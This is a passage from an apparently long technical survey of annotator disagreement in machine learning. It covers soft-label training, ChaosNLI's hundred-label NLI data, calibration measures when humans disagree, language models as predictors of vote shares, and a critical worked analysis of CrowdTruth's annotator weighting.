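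Uma and colleagues conclude that soft labels can beat gold labels on both kinds of score when each item has many labels from good annotators. CIFAR-10H has 51 labels per image. LabelMe has about 2.5, and its annotators matched the gold label only 69% of the time on average.

But LabelMe's gold labels are partly a matter of convention, because its categories overlap. When the researchers merged the eight categories into three broader ones, the majority vote's agreement with the gold labels rose from 77% to 95%. A network trained on gold labels can learn how the experts choose between overlapping categories, which raises its test score. Its lead of 12.5 points is therefore weak evidence that it is better at recognizing what the photographs show.

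Discarding the items that annotators disagreed about usually made results worse. For part-of-speech tagging, it reduced the accuracy of training on gold labels from 89.1% to 79.8%. The discarded items were evidently useful for training, though the smaller training set may explain some of the loss.

Soft scores can rank training methods differently. On CIFAR-10H, training on gold labels brought the network slightly closer to the workers' answers than training on soft labels did when distance was measured by Jensen–Shannon divergence (0.405 against 0.427, lower is better), but not when it was measured by cross-entropy.

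The target of the soft evaluation also varied, because Uma and colleagues used whichever soft label had worked best in training for each task. On the task about new and old information, that was MACE's credence, so a network could earn a perfect "soft" score by reproducing the confidence of a model built on the assumption that each item has one true answer. For textual entailment it was the softmax, which reduced the average entropy of the labels from 0.72 to 0.22. A perfect score on either task did not mean that a network had matched the share of people who gave each answer.

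### Soft labels beside a gold label

A network can also be trained on both kinds of label at once. In *Beyond Black & White*, Fornaciari, Plank and colleagues (2021) built networks with a main output that predicts the gold label and an additional one that predicts the label distribution. The total loss is the sum of the two outputs' losses. The outputs share most of the network, so what it learns about disagreement can affect its prediction of the gold label.

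They tested this on parts of speech in tweets and on deciding whether a proposed stem belongs to a word. Adding the second output raised accuracy from 85.7% to as much as 86.8% on the first task, and from 73.6% to as much as 77.1% on the second. The networks with the second output had more information than those trained on gold labels alone, because the gold labels did not come from the annotators' votes used for that output. They therefore repeated the experiment with majority votes in place of gold labels in training. Accuracy still improved, by up to 1.4 points for parts of speech and 6.1 for stems. For stems, however, F1 fell with two of the three versions of the additional loss in the first experiment and with all three in the second.

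One version reverses the divergence, from KL(P‖Q) to KL(Q‖P). It gave the best results in most of the tests, and Fornaciari and colleagues suggest that it encourages the network to concentrate on labels that annotators agree about. Singh and colleagues go further and wrongly state that, for shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the reversed divergence is lowest when the network puts all its probability on the first label. It is 0.51 at that point and zero when the network matches the shares. The direction therefore matters only when the network can't match them exactly.

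Fornaciari and colleagues reject a "black-and-white notion of truth" for complex tasks, but they score their networks only against gold labels because, they explain, there is no generally accepted way to score a predicted distribution. They also conjecture that soft labels work by reducing overfitting, the tendency of a network to learn the peculiarities of its training examples too closely. Someone who believes in a hidden fact could accept all of this. On that view, disagreement shows which items are difficult, the network learns to predict less confidently on them, and it still gives one answer that is scored as right or wrong.

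When Uma and colleagues ran the method on their six tasks, it raised accuracy on part-of-speech tagging from 89.1% to 90.1% but lowered it on CIFAR-10H from 65.6% to 62.3%.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

By late 2026, there was strong evidence that soft labels help networks predict how people's answers are spread, but mixed evidence that they improve accuracy. Singh and colleagues compared training on majority labels with training on soft labels, using 1,103 CIFAR-10H images selected to cover the whole range from agreement to disagreement. Accuracy was about the same (78.5% with majority labels and 78.1% with soft labels), but the KL divergence from people's answers was 0.41 with soft labels, compared with 0.60 with majority labels. On a politeness dataset, accuracy did not change either, and the divergence fell from 0.43 to 0.36. Accuracy improved only on the third dataset, which has 100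 judgements for each pair of sentences. The paper reports an average reduction in divergence of 32%, but that is the figure for CIFAR-10H alone. The average over the three datasets in its results is about 20%.

Soft labels seem to improve accuracy more when the items are more ambiguous. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) collected new labels for images of digits and separated the benefit of correcting wrong labels from the benefit of keeping the whole distribution. On a deliberately ambiguous set of digits, replacing the new majority label with the soft label added 4.0 to 7.1 points of accuracy for every type of network. Accuracy here means matching the most common human answer, so the gain does not depend on whether anyone meant to write a particular digit.

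*Evaluation protocols for historical script classification* (2026) found a similar but less certain benefit on 97 manuscript pages in transitional scripts. Soft labels brought predictions of regional style closer to an expert's scores, reducing the distance from 0.29 to about 0.2. In two repeated runs, however, only one of the differences was statistically significant, and soft labels had no clear benefit for classifying the other property, the script's mode.

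Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues (2025), in *Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation*, compared a wider range of training methods and found that the best results came from soft labels or from using each annotator's label separately, as the equivalence between the two would suggest. In *On the Interplay between Human Label Variation and Model Fairness*, Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues (2026) also report that keeping the variation made models fairer than majority-vote training did in some set-ups, even without any step designed to reduce bias.

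Kurniawan and colleagues also warn that a score based on divergence can be close to the maximum for a wrong prediction. Suppose 60% of people label an image "cat" and 40% "dog", and a network predicts 40% and 60%. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is only 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the goal is to predict the population's answers, the network is off by 20 percentage points. If the photograph shows a cat, the network has also named the wrong animal, and the mistake barely lowers its score.

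## A hundred judgements on whether one sentence follows from another

Every CIFAR-10 photograph, however blurred, shows a particular animal or vehicle. It is less clear what makes an answer correct in natural language inference (NLI), a standard test of whether software understands language. Annotators assume that one sentence, the premise, is true and decide what follows for a second sentence, the hypothesis. They choose "entailment" if the hypothesis is definitely true, "contradiction" if it is definitely false, and "neutral" if it could be either.

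One premise describes a person "gliding with a huge parachute attached to them" at sunrise. The hypothesis is that the person is falling to safety with the parachute. Of the first five annotators, three chose entailment, which became the gold label, and two chose neutral. Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, collected 100 more labels for this pair, 50 for entailment and 50 for neutral.

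Part of the difficulty is that NLI has two competing definitions, as Pavlick and Kwiatkowski explain in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (2019). In formal logic, a premise entails a hypothesis if the hypothesis is true in every possible situation where the premise is true. By that standard the parachute pair is neutral, since people sometimes glide to a bad landing. Language researchers mostly use a looser definition, under which a premise entails whatever a typical reader would infer is most likely true. This makes the correct label a fact about readers. If 93 of 100 readers draw the inference, there is an answer, but if 50 do, it's hard to say what the typical reader infers.

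Stricter guidelines could settle many such pairs by stipulating an answer, as Fine suggests for borderline cases. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski prefer to leave the task loosely defined, because they want software to draw the inferences that people draw in daily life. They study whether different people draw the same inferences.

### One peak or two

They took 100 pairs from each of five NLI datasets and had 50 people rate each pair. Raters moved a slider from −50 (the hypothesis is definitely not true) to 50 (definitely true). The researchers removed 14 raters whose answers correlated unusually poorly with other people's and 37 who gave too few usable ratings. This left 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each. Removing people for disagreeing could hide real disagreement, but the overall findings were the same with these raters included.

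The researchers reasoned that if the disagreement is only noise, the ratings of a pair should form a single bell curve centred on the true value. They set aside ten ratings per pair and fitted two models to the rest, a single bell curve and a mixture that could use several. They compared how probable each model made the ten unseen ratings. A second curve that only fitted chance patterns in the ratings used for fitting would predict the unseen ones worse.

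The mixture rarely did worse than a single curve. One curve was enough for most pairs, but for 20% of them the mixture gave a second curve a weight above 0.2, so a sizeable second group of answers reappeared among people whose ratings were not used to fit the model. In one such pair, the answer depended on whether swatting something is necessarily forceful.

This is good evidence that random error isn't the whole explanation, but it doesn't rule out other kinds of error. If a third of readers misread a sentence in the same way, their ratings will form a second peak in every sample. Two bell curves can also fit better than one when the ratings have only one peak, if they pile up at one end of the slider and trail off towards the middle.

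Raters might also disagree because short sentences leave out details that each person fills in differently. To test this, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski built new pairs from Wikipedia sentences by swapping one word, and showed people the two words alone, the two sentences, or a full paragraph followed by the altered sentence. The variance of the ratings rose with context, from 0.34 for words to 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. The advantage of the mixture over the single curve roughly doubled from words to sentences, but did not rise significantly from sentences to paragraphs. The last increase in variance may therefore reflect tired readers more than competing interpretations, since the researchers acknowledge that long texts take more effort to read.

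Many NLI premises are captions of photographs, so Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026), in *In the Eye of the Beholder*, had five annotators judge a hypothesis first from the caption and later from the photograph. They used 225 pairs whose original label was neutral, chosen so that the photograph would often change the answer. The most common answer changed for about half of the pairs. Disagreement fell for 63 pairs and rose for 85, and average entropy increased from 0.47 to 0.54 bits, a difference small enough to be chance. When annotators split three to two, most evidently didn't think they were guessing, since they still rated their confidence at about 4.7 out of 6, compared with 5.4 when all five agreed.

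### ChaosNLI

Nie and colleagues built ChaosNLI to study how whole populations answer. It has 100 labels for each of 4,645 items. Of these, 3,113 are sentence pairs from two NLI datasets, SNLI and MNLI, and the researchers chose only pairs on which the original five annotators had split three to two. The sample is therefore "restricted toward high disagreement", as *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?* (2026) puts it, and is weak evidence of how often people disagree on NLI in general. The other 1,532 items come from αNLI, in which people choose the more likely of two explanations for how a story got from its beginning to its end.

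Like the CIFAR-10H team, the researchers used easy check items to keep out careless workers. They chose items on which more than 95% of 50 earlier annotators had agreed. So they still treated some answers as correct, even though they had designed the project to record differences of opinion.

The new majority differed from the old label on 25% of the SNLI pairs, 32% of the MNLI pairs and 11% of the αNLI items. One premise describes a woman wearing headphones and sitting on a bench. The original majority thought it followed that she was listening to music, but 93 of the 100 new annotators chose neutral.

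Small samples alone could produce changes on this scale. Suppose a pair has two plausible labels and a share q of the population holds the minority view. If five people drawn at random split three to two, the chance that the three hold the minority view is q. If the population is split 60/40, a three-to-two vote gives the wrong majority 40% of the time. Even for the woman with headphones, the chance is 7%.

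A hundred labels give a much more stable estimate of how people's answers are distributed. For 200 items from each of the three sources, Nie and colleagues collected another 100 labels from entirely different people. They compared the two sets by Jensen–Shannon distance, the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, and the average distance was between 0.04 and 0.07. The majority label was less stable, since chance decides the majority in a sample when the population is evenly split. It differed between the two groups on 14% of the MNLI pairs.

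No language model of the time came close to this. On the SNLI pairs, the best model was 0.22 from the human distribution, compared with 0.38 for a baseline that gave every label the same probability. On the MNLI pairs, the baseline was 0.302 away and every model was slightly further. The models' accuracy against the new majority label fell from about 90% on the items with the most agreement to about 50% on those with the least. Accuracy was also a poor predictor of how well a model matched the human distribution. DistilBERT, a small model, had the lowest accuracy on the SNLI and MNLI pairs but the best KL divergence of any model there.

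### What lasting disagreement can establish

ChaosNLI and the slider study both show that, for some sentence pairs, disagreement will not go away if a project pays for more labels. Going from 100 labels to 10,000 cuts the standard error of a 60% share from about five percentage points to half a point, but the share stays where it is, so a project that buys more labels for these pairs in the hope of consensus is wasting its money.

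These pairs may still have correct answers. *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing* (2020) examines complement coercion, which occurs in sentences like "she began the book", where the reader has to supply a missing activity such as reading. Crowd workers disagreed about what such sentences imply. The paper attributes this to the difficulty of imagining a different scenario and says that "only one of the labels is typically correct". If 40% of people reliably fail to think of the relevant scenario, asking more people won't reduce that share.

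Some of the split may also come from people who waver. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) cites a study that found annotators inconsistent about 25% of the time. To tell which minority answers are mistakes, researchers need to know why people gave them.

### Asking annotators for their reasons

Plank prefers the term "human label variation" to "disagreement", because "disagreement" suggests that the views cannot all be right, and she keeps "error" for mistakes such as lapses of attention. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) based a labelling and review procedure on this distinction. They applied it to the 500 sentence pairs that Chew and colleagues analysed, which come from the MNLI part of ChaosNLI. The four annotators could give a pair more than one label, but had to write a one-sentence explanation for each label. In the review, they judged whether each of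 the 1,933 explanations, including their own, made sense for its label.

A label counts as an error if every annotator who gave it later rejected their own explanation for it, and as legitimate variation if at least one stood by their explanation. For a premise about people who made little effort to convert local inhabitants in Asia, one annotator chose entailment and explained that "the speaker does not understand", though neither sentence has such a speaker. All four annotators, including the one who wrote this explanation, rejected it.

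Before the review, the 500 pairs had a total of 878 different labels, or 1.76 per pair. Afterwards, 749 remained, or 1.50 per pair. About 15% of the labels were therefore errors, and many pairs still had more than one acceptable label.

This restores a standard of correctness without restoring the single gold label. Each pair has a set of acceptable labels, and choosing a label outside it is a mistake. For the parachute pair, the set might contain entailment and neutral but not contradiction. Someone who believes in indeterminacy can accept this, because Fine's theory also allows for definite mistakes outside the borderline region. A relativist can accept it too if each label in the set is correct from some reader's perspective. Someone who believes in one hidden fact would say that the review caught only the mistakes people could recognise.

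The method's weak point is that the result depends on who judges the explanations. In another pair, the premise puts the price of a newspaper preprint "as low as 5 or 6 cents", and the hypothesis is that preprints can cost as much as $5. One annotator chose contradiction because the text gives a price in cents. On review that annotator rejected the explanation, but two of the other three accepted it, so the label is an error by the annotator's own judgement but valid by the majority of peers. Across the dataset, requiring approval from at least two peers instead of from the label's own annotator would have left 642 labels, or 1.28 per pair. An annotator can also stick to a bad reason, or give up a good one after reading what others wrote.

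Even so, the results show that an unpopular answer is not necessarily wrong. Weber-Genzel and colleagues ranked the labels by how few of ChaosNLI's 100 annotators had chosen them. Of the 100 least popular labels, only 35 were later judged errors by the people who had assigned and explained them. The lowest 100 contained 47 errors when the labels were ranked by peers' approvals of the explanations, and 46 when ranked by GPT-4's ratings of the same explanations.

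*EVADE* (2025) applies the two rounds to language models, which write explanations for labels and then rate them. Dropping labels with poorly rated explanations brought the remaining distribution closer to ChaosNLI's, but a stricter cut-off moved it away again, perhaps because it removed legitimate readings. But ChaosNLI's labels also contain mistakes, so closeness to them is an imperfect test.

### What a confident answer should mean on a 60/40 pair

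Disagreement also complicates calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. A calibrated model should be correct on 90% of the items where it gives its top answer a probability of 0.9. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group. Accuracy normally means agreement with the majority label. In *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) argue that this makes the measure meaningless when people disagree.

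Suppose that, for every sentence pair in a test, 60% of people choose neutral and 40% choose entailment. A model that assigns those labels probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 has a confidence of 0.6 on every pair. Its top answer always matches the majority label, so its accuracy is 1 and its calibration error is 0.4. To reduce that error to zero, it would have to assign neutral a probability of 1, even though 40% of people choose entailment. If each prediction were instead compared with the label chosen by one random person, neutral would be right 60% of the time and the original model would be perfectly calibrated.

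Baan and colleagues propose three measures that compare a model with the label distribution, item by item:

- The entropy error is the entropy of the model's probabilities minus the entropy of the human labels. It is negative when the model is more decided than people are.
- The ranking score is the share of items on which the model puts all the labels in the same order as people do.
- The distribution error is the total variation distance, ½ Σ |q − p|, where q is the model's probability for a label and p is the share of people who chose it.

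The table applies them to three possible predictions for the 60/40 pairs, using natural logarithms for entropy.

| Neutral / entailment | Calibration error against majority | Entropy error | Same ranking? | Distribution error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 / 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 | yes | 0 |
| 0.95 / 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.47 | yes | 0.35 |
| 0.40 / 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | no | 0.20 |

The second model is overconfident but scores best on calibration against the majority label. The third model has the right amount of uncertainty but reverses the probabilities of the labels, an error that the entropy measure cannot detect.

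Baan and colleagues found the same pattern on ChaosNLI's SNLI pairs. An "oracle" whose output was the human distribution had a calibration error of 0.25, worse than the 0.14 of RoBERTa, an ordinary language model. They then applied temperature scaling, a common remedy that softens or sharpens all of a model's probabilities by the same rule without changing its top answers. RoBERTa's calibration error fell to 0.03, but its distribution error only from 0.26 to 0.22. Scaling left fewer pairs with very large distribution errors, but also fewer with almost none.

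Baan and colleagues' argument is convincing if the target is a share of the population. Someone who thinks each pair has one true label could still defend the old measure. On Dawid and Skene's assumptions, a vote of 60 to 40 leaves little doubt about the true label, so a confidence of 0.95 is more accurate than 0.6. Baan and colleagues rule out this defence by assuming that such pairs have no real gold label. Without that assumption, people can accept that the two scores measure different things without accepting that the oracle's 0.25 is absurd.

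The new measures also count mistakes as part of the target. Suppose 60 people choose neutral, 30 choose entailment and 10 choose contradiction, and the ten who chose contradiction misread the sentence. A model that predicts two thirds neutral and one third entailment matches the legitimate answers exactly, but has a distribution error of 0.10. Baan and colleagues acknowledge that real disagreement is still hard to separate from noise. The measures also need many labels per item. With only one label for each 60/40 pair, a model would get its lowest average distribution error by giving neutral a probability of 1, which is the overconfidence the measures are meant to prevent.

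### Language models as predictors of the split

Soft-label training can teach a model to predict such shares directly. *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Chen, Hull and colleagues, 2026) tested seven general-purpose open models on ChaosNLI without that training, and compared the probability of each answer before and after the model wrote out a long chain of reasoning. After the reasoning, the probabilities were closer to the human distribution in 19 of 21 comparisons. Accuracy rose for every model on SNLI and αNLI, but fell for five of the seven on MNLI.

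The researchers then gave each model reasoning written by the others. On MNLI, the choice of reasoning text accounted for about 99% of the variation in accuracy, but only 9% of the variation in distance from the human distribution. The choice of model reading the text accounted for 83% of the variation in distance. The reasoning therefore mostly determines the top answer, while the probabilities of the other answers depend mostly on the model. These probabilities may not be the best guide to what a model can predict about people, since *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) cites evidence that other ways of eliciting a distribution work better than using token probabilities or repeated samples.

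In *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026), people and models rated how likely a conclusion was on a scale. People often chose the middle of the scale, while the models' ratings clustered at the two ends. Instructing a model to answer as a person with a particular background did not make its ratings vary as much as people's.

Many models can also be treated as a crowd. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) had 32 models each give one label to 1,000 items from each part of ChaosNLI. They then estimated how many randomly chosen human labels would come as close to the human vote shares as the models' votes did, measured by squared error. The 32 models were worth 2.3 human labels on MNLI, 3.8 on SNLI and 3.4 on αNLI. Adding more models would hardly help, because the models tend to depart from people's answers in the same direction. The paper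 projects that even an unlimited number of similar models would be worth no more than about four people.

A low figure doesn't necessarily mean that the models reason badly. Suppose all 32 gave the majority label on every 60/40 pair. They would get a perfect score under hard evaluation, but their squared error would be 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32. One random human label has an expected squared error of 1 − (0.6² + 0.4²) = 0.48, and m labels have 0.48/m, so the whole panel would be equivalent to 1.5 people.

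## CrowdTruth and medical relation extraction

CrowdTruth tries to measure both how annotators disagree and which of them were paying attention. Collecting a hundred labels per item shows only the disagreement. Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty developed the method largely on medical relation extraction, in which annotators see a sentence with two highlighted medical terms and choose the relation that the sentence expresses between them, such as "treats", "causes" or "side effect".

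### Truth as agreement

Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, claim that truth is "entirely relative" everywhere except in mathematics, and that the nearest thing to it is what people agree on. They list seven myths about annotation: that every example has one correct interpretation, that disagreement is bad, that detailed guidelines help, that one annotator is enough, that experts are better, that all examples should count equally, and that labels stay valid forever. In a review of research from 2020 to 2025, Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that the idea of "ground truth" leads researchers to treat disagreement as technical noise.

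Aroyo and Welty give the example of a sentence about patients with kidney failure who receive gadolinium agents and "show signs of" nephrogenic systemic fibrosis. Some annotators chose "causes" and others chose "side effect". By definition, "causes" requires the drug to be sufficient for the disease, while "side effect" requires only that the drug may lead to it. But most experts can't tell from the sentence which one applies, and Aroyo and Welty conclude that the correct interpretation is a matter of opinion.

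That conclusion goes beyond the evidence. An epistemicist would also expect experts to be unable to tell which label is correct. And if the sentence leaves open how strong the link is, the case is indeterminate, and nobody's opinion makes either label correct.

The claim about truth is also narrower than it sounds. All annotators chose "treats" for a sentence that calls antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus. They disagreed about a sentence that says that when antibiotics were in short supply, DDT was used against the insects that spread typhus. Antibiotics treat typhus however annotators label the second sentence. Their disagreement was about what that sentence expresses, and someone can be a relativist about that without being a relativist about medicine.

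The two halves of the claim also conflict. If truth is relative, a minority can be right from its own perspective, but if truth is consensus, the minority is wrong. Aroyo and Welty sometimes lean towards relative truth, as when they say that annotators would have labelled Osama bin Laden a hero in the 1990s and a terrorist after 2001, and that both labels are valid if one takes the time into account. But their method for scoring annotators depends on truth being consensus.

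CrowdTruth's slogan that disagreement is "not noise but signal" also allows for error. CrowdTruth treats disagreement as a possible sign of an ambiguous sentence, a vague relation, or poor work by an annotator. Poor work is noise in the ordinary sense, so the method needs a way to tell it from the other two.

### Item, annotator and label

CrowdTruth adapts a triangle that Ogden and Richards used in 1923 to explain meaning, with a sign, an interpreter and the thing the sign refers to at its corners. These become the item, the annotator and the label, and a problem at any corner can cause disagreement. *CrowdTruth 2.0* (Dumitrache, Inel and colleagues, 2018) gives each corner a quality score between 0 and 1. Each score depends on the other two, to avoid penalizing an item for careless annotators or annotators for an unclear item.

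An annotator's answer to an item is a list with a 1 for each label they chose and a 0 for every other label. The similarity of two lists x and y is a weighted cosine:

sim(x, y) = Σ L_a x_a y_a / √(Σ L_a x_a² × Σ L_a y_a²)

where L_a is the quality of label a and the sums run over the labels. It is 1 if two people chose the same labels and 0 if they have none in common. With I_u for the quality of item u and W_i for the quality of annotator i, the scores are:

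- **Item quality** is the average similarity between pairs of annotators on the item, with better annotators counting for more: I_u = Σ W_i W_j sim(i, j) / Σ W_i W_j.
- **Annotator quality** is the product of two kinds of agreement, W_i = G_i × H_i. G_i = Σ I_u sim(i, rest) / Σ I_u compares each of the annotator's answers with the sum of everyone else's answers to that item. H_i = Σ W_j I_u sim(i, j) / Σ W_j I_u compares the annotator with each other person separately.
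- **Label quality** measures how reliably people choose a label together: L_a = Σ W_i W_j P_a(i|j) / Σ W_i W_j. Here P_a(i|j) is the chance that annotator i chooses label a on an item where annotator j has chosen it, with clearer items counting for more.
- **The item–label score** is the weighted share of annotators who chose the label: S_ua = Σ W_i x_ia / Σ W_i, where x_ia is 1 if annotator i chose it and 0 otherwise.

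The calculation starts with every quality equal to 1, computes new values, puts those back into the formulas and repeats until they stop changing.

This loop resembles the one in Dawid and Skene's model, but it has no hidden true class. Uma and colleagues describe CrowdTruth as a form of aggregation that doesn't assume a gold label. The item–label score can be 0.6 without implying that the other 0.4 is error. However, the score is a weighted share of the people who chose the label, and the only evidence for how much weight someone should get is how far they agree with everyone else.

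### Seven people against three

Suppose, for example, that ten people label a set of items, and on every item the same seven choose A and the same three choose B. With all weights equal, each of the seven agrees with six of nine colleagues (H = 0.667). The other nine people's answers total six A's and three B's, so G = 6/√(6² + 3²) = 0.894 and the quality is about 0.60. Each of the three agrees with two of nine colleagues (H = 0.222). The other nine people's answers total seven A's and two B's, so G = 2/√(7² + 2²) = 0.275 and the quality is about 0.06.

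The score for A is then 7 × 0.60 / (7 × 0.60 + 3 × 0.06), or about 0.96, so one pass turns a 70/30 split into 96/4. If the label qualities stay at 1, a second pass reduces B's share to 0.4%, and more passes push it towards zero. Updating the label qualities would speed this up, since B's label quality would also fall. With the first-pass weights, item quality rises from 0.53 to 0.91, so the item looks fairly clear even though three people in ten dissent.

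The table compares first-pass scores for different kinds of annotator in a group of ten. In the third row, three people toss a coin for each item while the other seven always choose A. In the last row, every item still splits seven to three, but each person is in the minority equally often.

| Annotator | Agreement with individuals (H) | Agreement with the group (G) | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of seven who always choose A | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.60 |
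| One of three who always choose B | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.06 |
| One of three who toss a coin | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| Anyone, if the minority rotates | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.38 |

A consistent dissenter is therefore treated much like a careless annotator, and here scores lower than someone answering at random. Someone who clicked A every time without reading would score as well as the thoughtful members of the majority.

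Aroyo and Welty's verbal description of a low-quality annotator is more lenient. It covers only those who consistently disagree with the crowd and don't generally agree with any other annotator. The three who choose B always agree with one another, so they would pass that test. Dumitrache and colleagues likewise say that comparing annotators in pairs helps to find "communities of thought". But the formula averages the pairs, so an annotator who agrees with only two of nine others gets a low score. An analyst looking for such a community would have to examine the pairs before averaging them.

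### The case for the weights

A defender of CrowdTruth can reply that the weights are meant to remove spam, meaning answers from people who click through a task without doing it, and that real disagreement rarely looks like the constructed case. If the dissenters vary from item to item, as in the last row of the table, everyone has equal weight and the score stays at exactly 70/30, so the method fully preserves the disagreement.

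The weights also reduce a minority's influence only modestly when annotators agree about most items. In the earlier hypothetical project, where three of ten annotators objected to a slur in 20 of the 100 comments, Dawid and Skene's model gave those 20 a probability of almost 1 of being harmless. With CrowdTruth, the three annotators' share of the vote on those comments falls from 30% to 25% on the first pass and then settles at about 27%, because the disputed comments get a lower item quality and count for less when the annotators are scored. *Finding the Ground-Truth from Multiple Labellers* (2021) describes the reverse effect. If 19 of 20 people choose one label, the item looks clear, so the one dissenter is penalized heavily.

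CrowdTruth is thus good at preserving disagreement that comes from the item, but it tends to discount disagreement that comes from the annotator. This suits sentences that can be read in two ways, but not a relativist, who wants to preserve settled differences between people.

Some CrowdTruth projects also remove annotators altogether before scoring the items. In *Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth*, Dumitrache, Inel and colleagues (2018) marked people as spammers if their agreement scores fell outside the standard deviation for the task, and checked samples of the results by hand. Their stated aim is "not to penalize disagreement with the majority" but to find people who disagree constantly. Yet when annotators form two fixed camps of unequal size, the smaller camp is always more than one standard deviation below the average, no matter how small the difference between the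 camps. Without the manual check, this rule would remove the three annotators who object to the slur, although the weights would have left them with 27%. In a real project, the presence of actual spammers might widen the spread enough that the rule would not remove these three.

Aroyo and Welty report that their CrowdTruth measures were more than 90% effective at identifying low-quality annotators. In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) got much worse results on two more subjective datasets: the chatbot-safety dataset DICES-350, with 123 annotators, and a survey of 207 crowdworkers about their work. Earlier researchers had used quality checks to identify 19 spammers in the first and 40 in the second. Fleisig and colleagues ranked everyone by CrowdTruth's annotator quality and removed people starting with the lowest-ranked.

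On DICES-350, treating every annotator as genuine is correct for 85% of them, since only 19 of the 123 are spammers. Removing annotators by their CrowdTruth score soon gave lower accuracy than this, which means it removed more genuine annotators than spammers. It also reduced the variety of labels more than the other methods did. Most spammers had much the same pattern of answers as everyone else, and those who stood out tended to give nearly the same answer every time. A spammer who always gives the most common answer can score quite well on agreement. Fleisig and colleagues advise removing fewer than 5% of annotators with any of the methods they tested.

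This is strong evidence against using CrowdTruth to filter annotators on tasks like these, though only two datasets with known spammers were available. It is weaker evidence against the method on medical sentences, because an annotator who disagrees with everyone there is more likely to have misunderstood something.

### Crowd labels against medical students' labels

*Crowdsourcing Ground Truth for Medical Relation Extraction* (Dumitrache, Aroyo and Welty, 2017) tests whether crowd labels can replace expert ones. Software picked 3,984 sentences from the abstracts of medical papers because each mentioned two terms that a medical database lists as related, though the sentence itself may not express the relation. Fifteen annotators per sentence chose from twelve relations, "other" and "none", and could select more than one. For 975 of the sentences, a medical student who had just taken the US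 licensing exam also judged whether the relation was there. The crowd cost $0.66 per sentence and the student about $2.00, so the crowd cost about a third as much, although the paper says two thirds.

The researchers used an earlier version of the item–label score, which is the cosine between the crowd's vote totals and a list with a 1 for the relation being scored and a 0 for every other relation. For a sentence in which a bone disease is "a general complication" of kidney failure, ten people chose "causes", two chose "symptom" and three other relations got one vote each, so the score for "causes" is 10/√107, or 0.97. A sentence with six votes for "causes" and four for "side effect" would score 0.83 for "causes" and 0.55 for "side effect".

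They counted a relation as present if its score was at least 0.5 and gave clearer sentences more weight in training. The sentence with six votes for "causes" and four for the other relation would count as expressing both, whereas a majority vote would keep only "causes". This is an improvement for a sentence that supports two readings. But Aroyo and Welty describe the score as the probability that the sentence expresses the relation. That makes it a credence in a fact about the sentence, which fits badly with their rejection of a single truth.

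The researchers trained the same software on four sets of labels for the 975 sentences, separately for "causes" and "treats".

| Training labels | F1, "causes" | F1, "treats" |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd, with CrowdTruth scores | 0.642 | 0.854 |
| Medical students | 0.638 | 0.832 |
| Database only | 0.575 | 0.856 |
| One random crowd annotator | 0.483 | 0.811 |

Software trained on crowd labels did about as well as software trained on the students' labels. The difference for "causes" was statistically significant but tiny, and the differences between the top three for "treats" were not significant. The crowd-trained software found 74% of the sentences that express "causes", compared with 60% for the student-trained software, but only 57% of the sentences it flagged were correct, compared with 67%.

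The crowd labels also had a small advantage because the researchers tried several cut-offs for the crowd scores and reported the one that worked best, which could easily account for a gap of 0.004. When they trained on all 3,984 sentences, not all of which had student labels, the crowd labels scored higher than the database labels on both "causes" (0.640 to 0.619) and "treats" (0.880 to 0.736).

### Who decides when the crowd is wrong

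To calculate F1, the researchers needed a correct answer for every test sentence. They accepted the label when the crowd and the student agreed, and chose it themselves when the two disagreed. By this standard, the crowd's labels had an F1 of 0.907 for "causes" and 0.966 for "treats", compared with 0.844 and 0.912 for the students' labels.

The team's decisions are hard to reconcile with the theory that truth is consensus. One sentence states that instability of bone fragments is regarded as the most important factor in the development of pseudoarthrosis, a fracture that fails to heal. The highlighted terms were "bone" and "pseudoarthrosis". The crowd gave "causes" a score of 0.93, but the team ruled this wrong, presumably because the instability causes the condition and the bone does not. The team was probably right, which is possible only if the correct answer does not depend on what most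 annotators say.

The students made a different mistake, tending to mark a relation they knew to be true even when the sentence didn't express it. For example, they chose "causes" for a sentence saying only that a doctor was the first to describe "the relation" between haemophilia and a joint disease that results from it.

The team couldn't decide on 32 sentences for "causes" and 15 for "treats", and left them out of the test. In many of these, the two terms had a loose connection that the team could not count as either the presence or the absence of the relation. These sentences are the best candidates in the dataset for indeterminacy, and Dumitrache and colleagues acknowledge that removing them put a method designed for such cases at a disadvantage. Still, the crowd did not always find them difficult. It gave "treats" a score of 0.995 for "Will giving Acetaminophen prevent the pain of the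 immunization?" If the researchers' indecision is a guide, a high score doesn't show that a sentence has a clear answer.

In the paper with the spam rule, Dumitrache and colleagues compared CrowdTruth with majority voting on medical sentences, tweets, news and sounds. On the medical sentences, CrowdTruth's labels had an F1 of 0.908 and the majority's had 0.847, but where the crowd and the expert disagreed, one of the authors had chosen the test label. When they used the experts' labels alone as the standard, the two methods were about equal.

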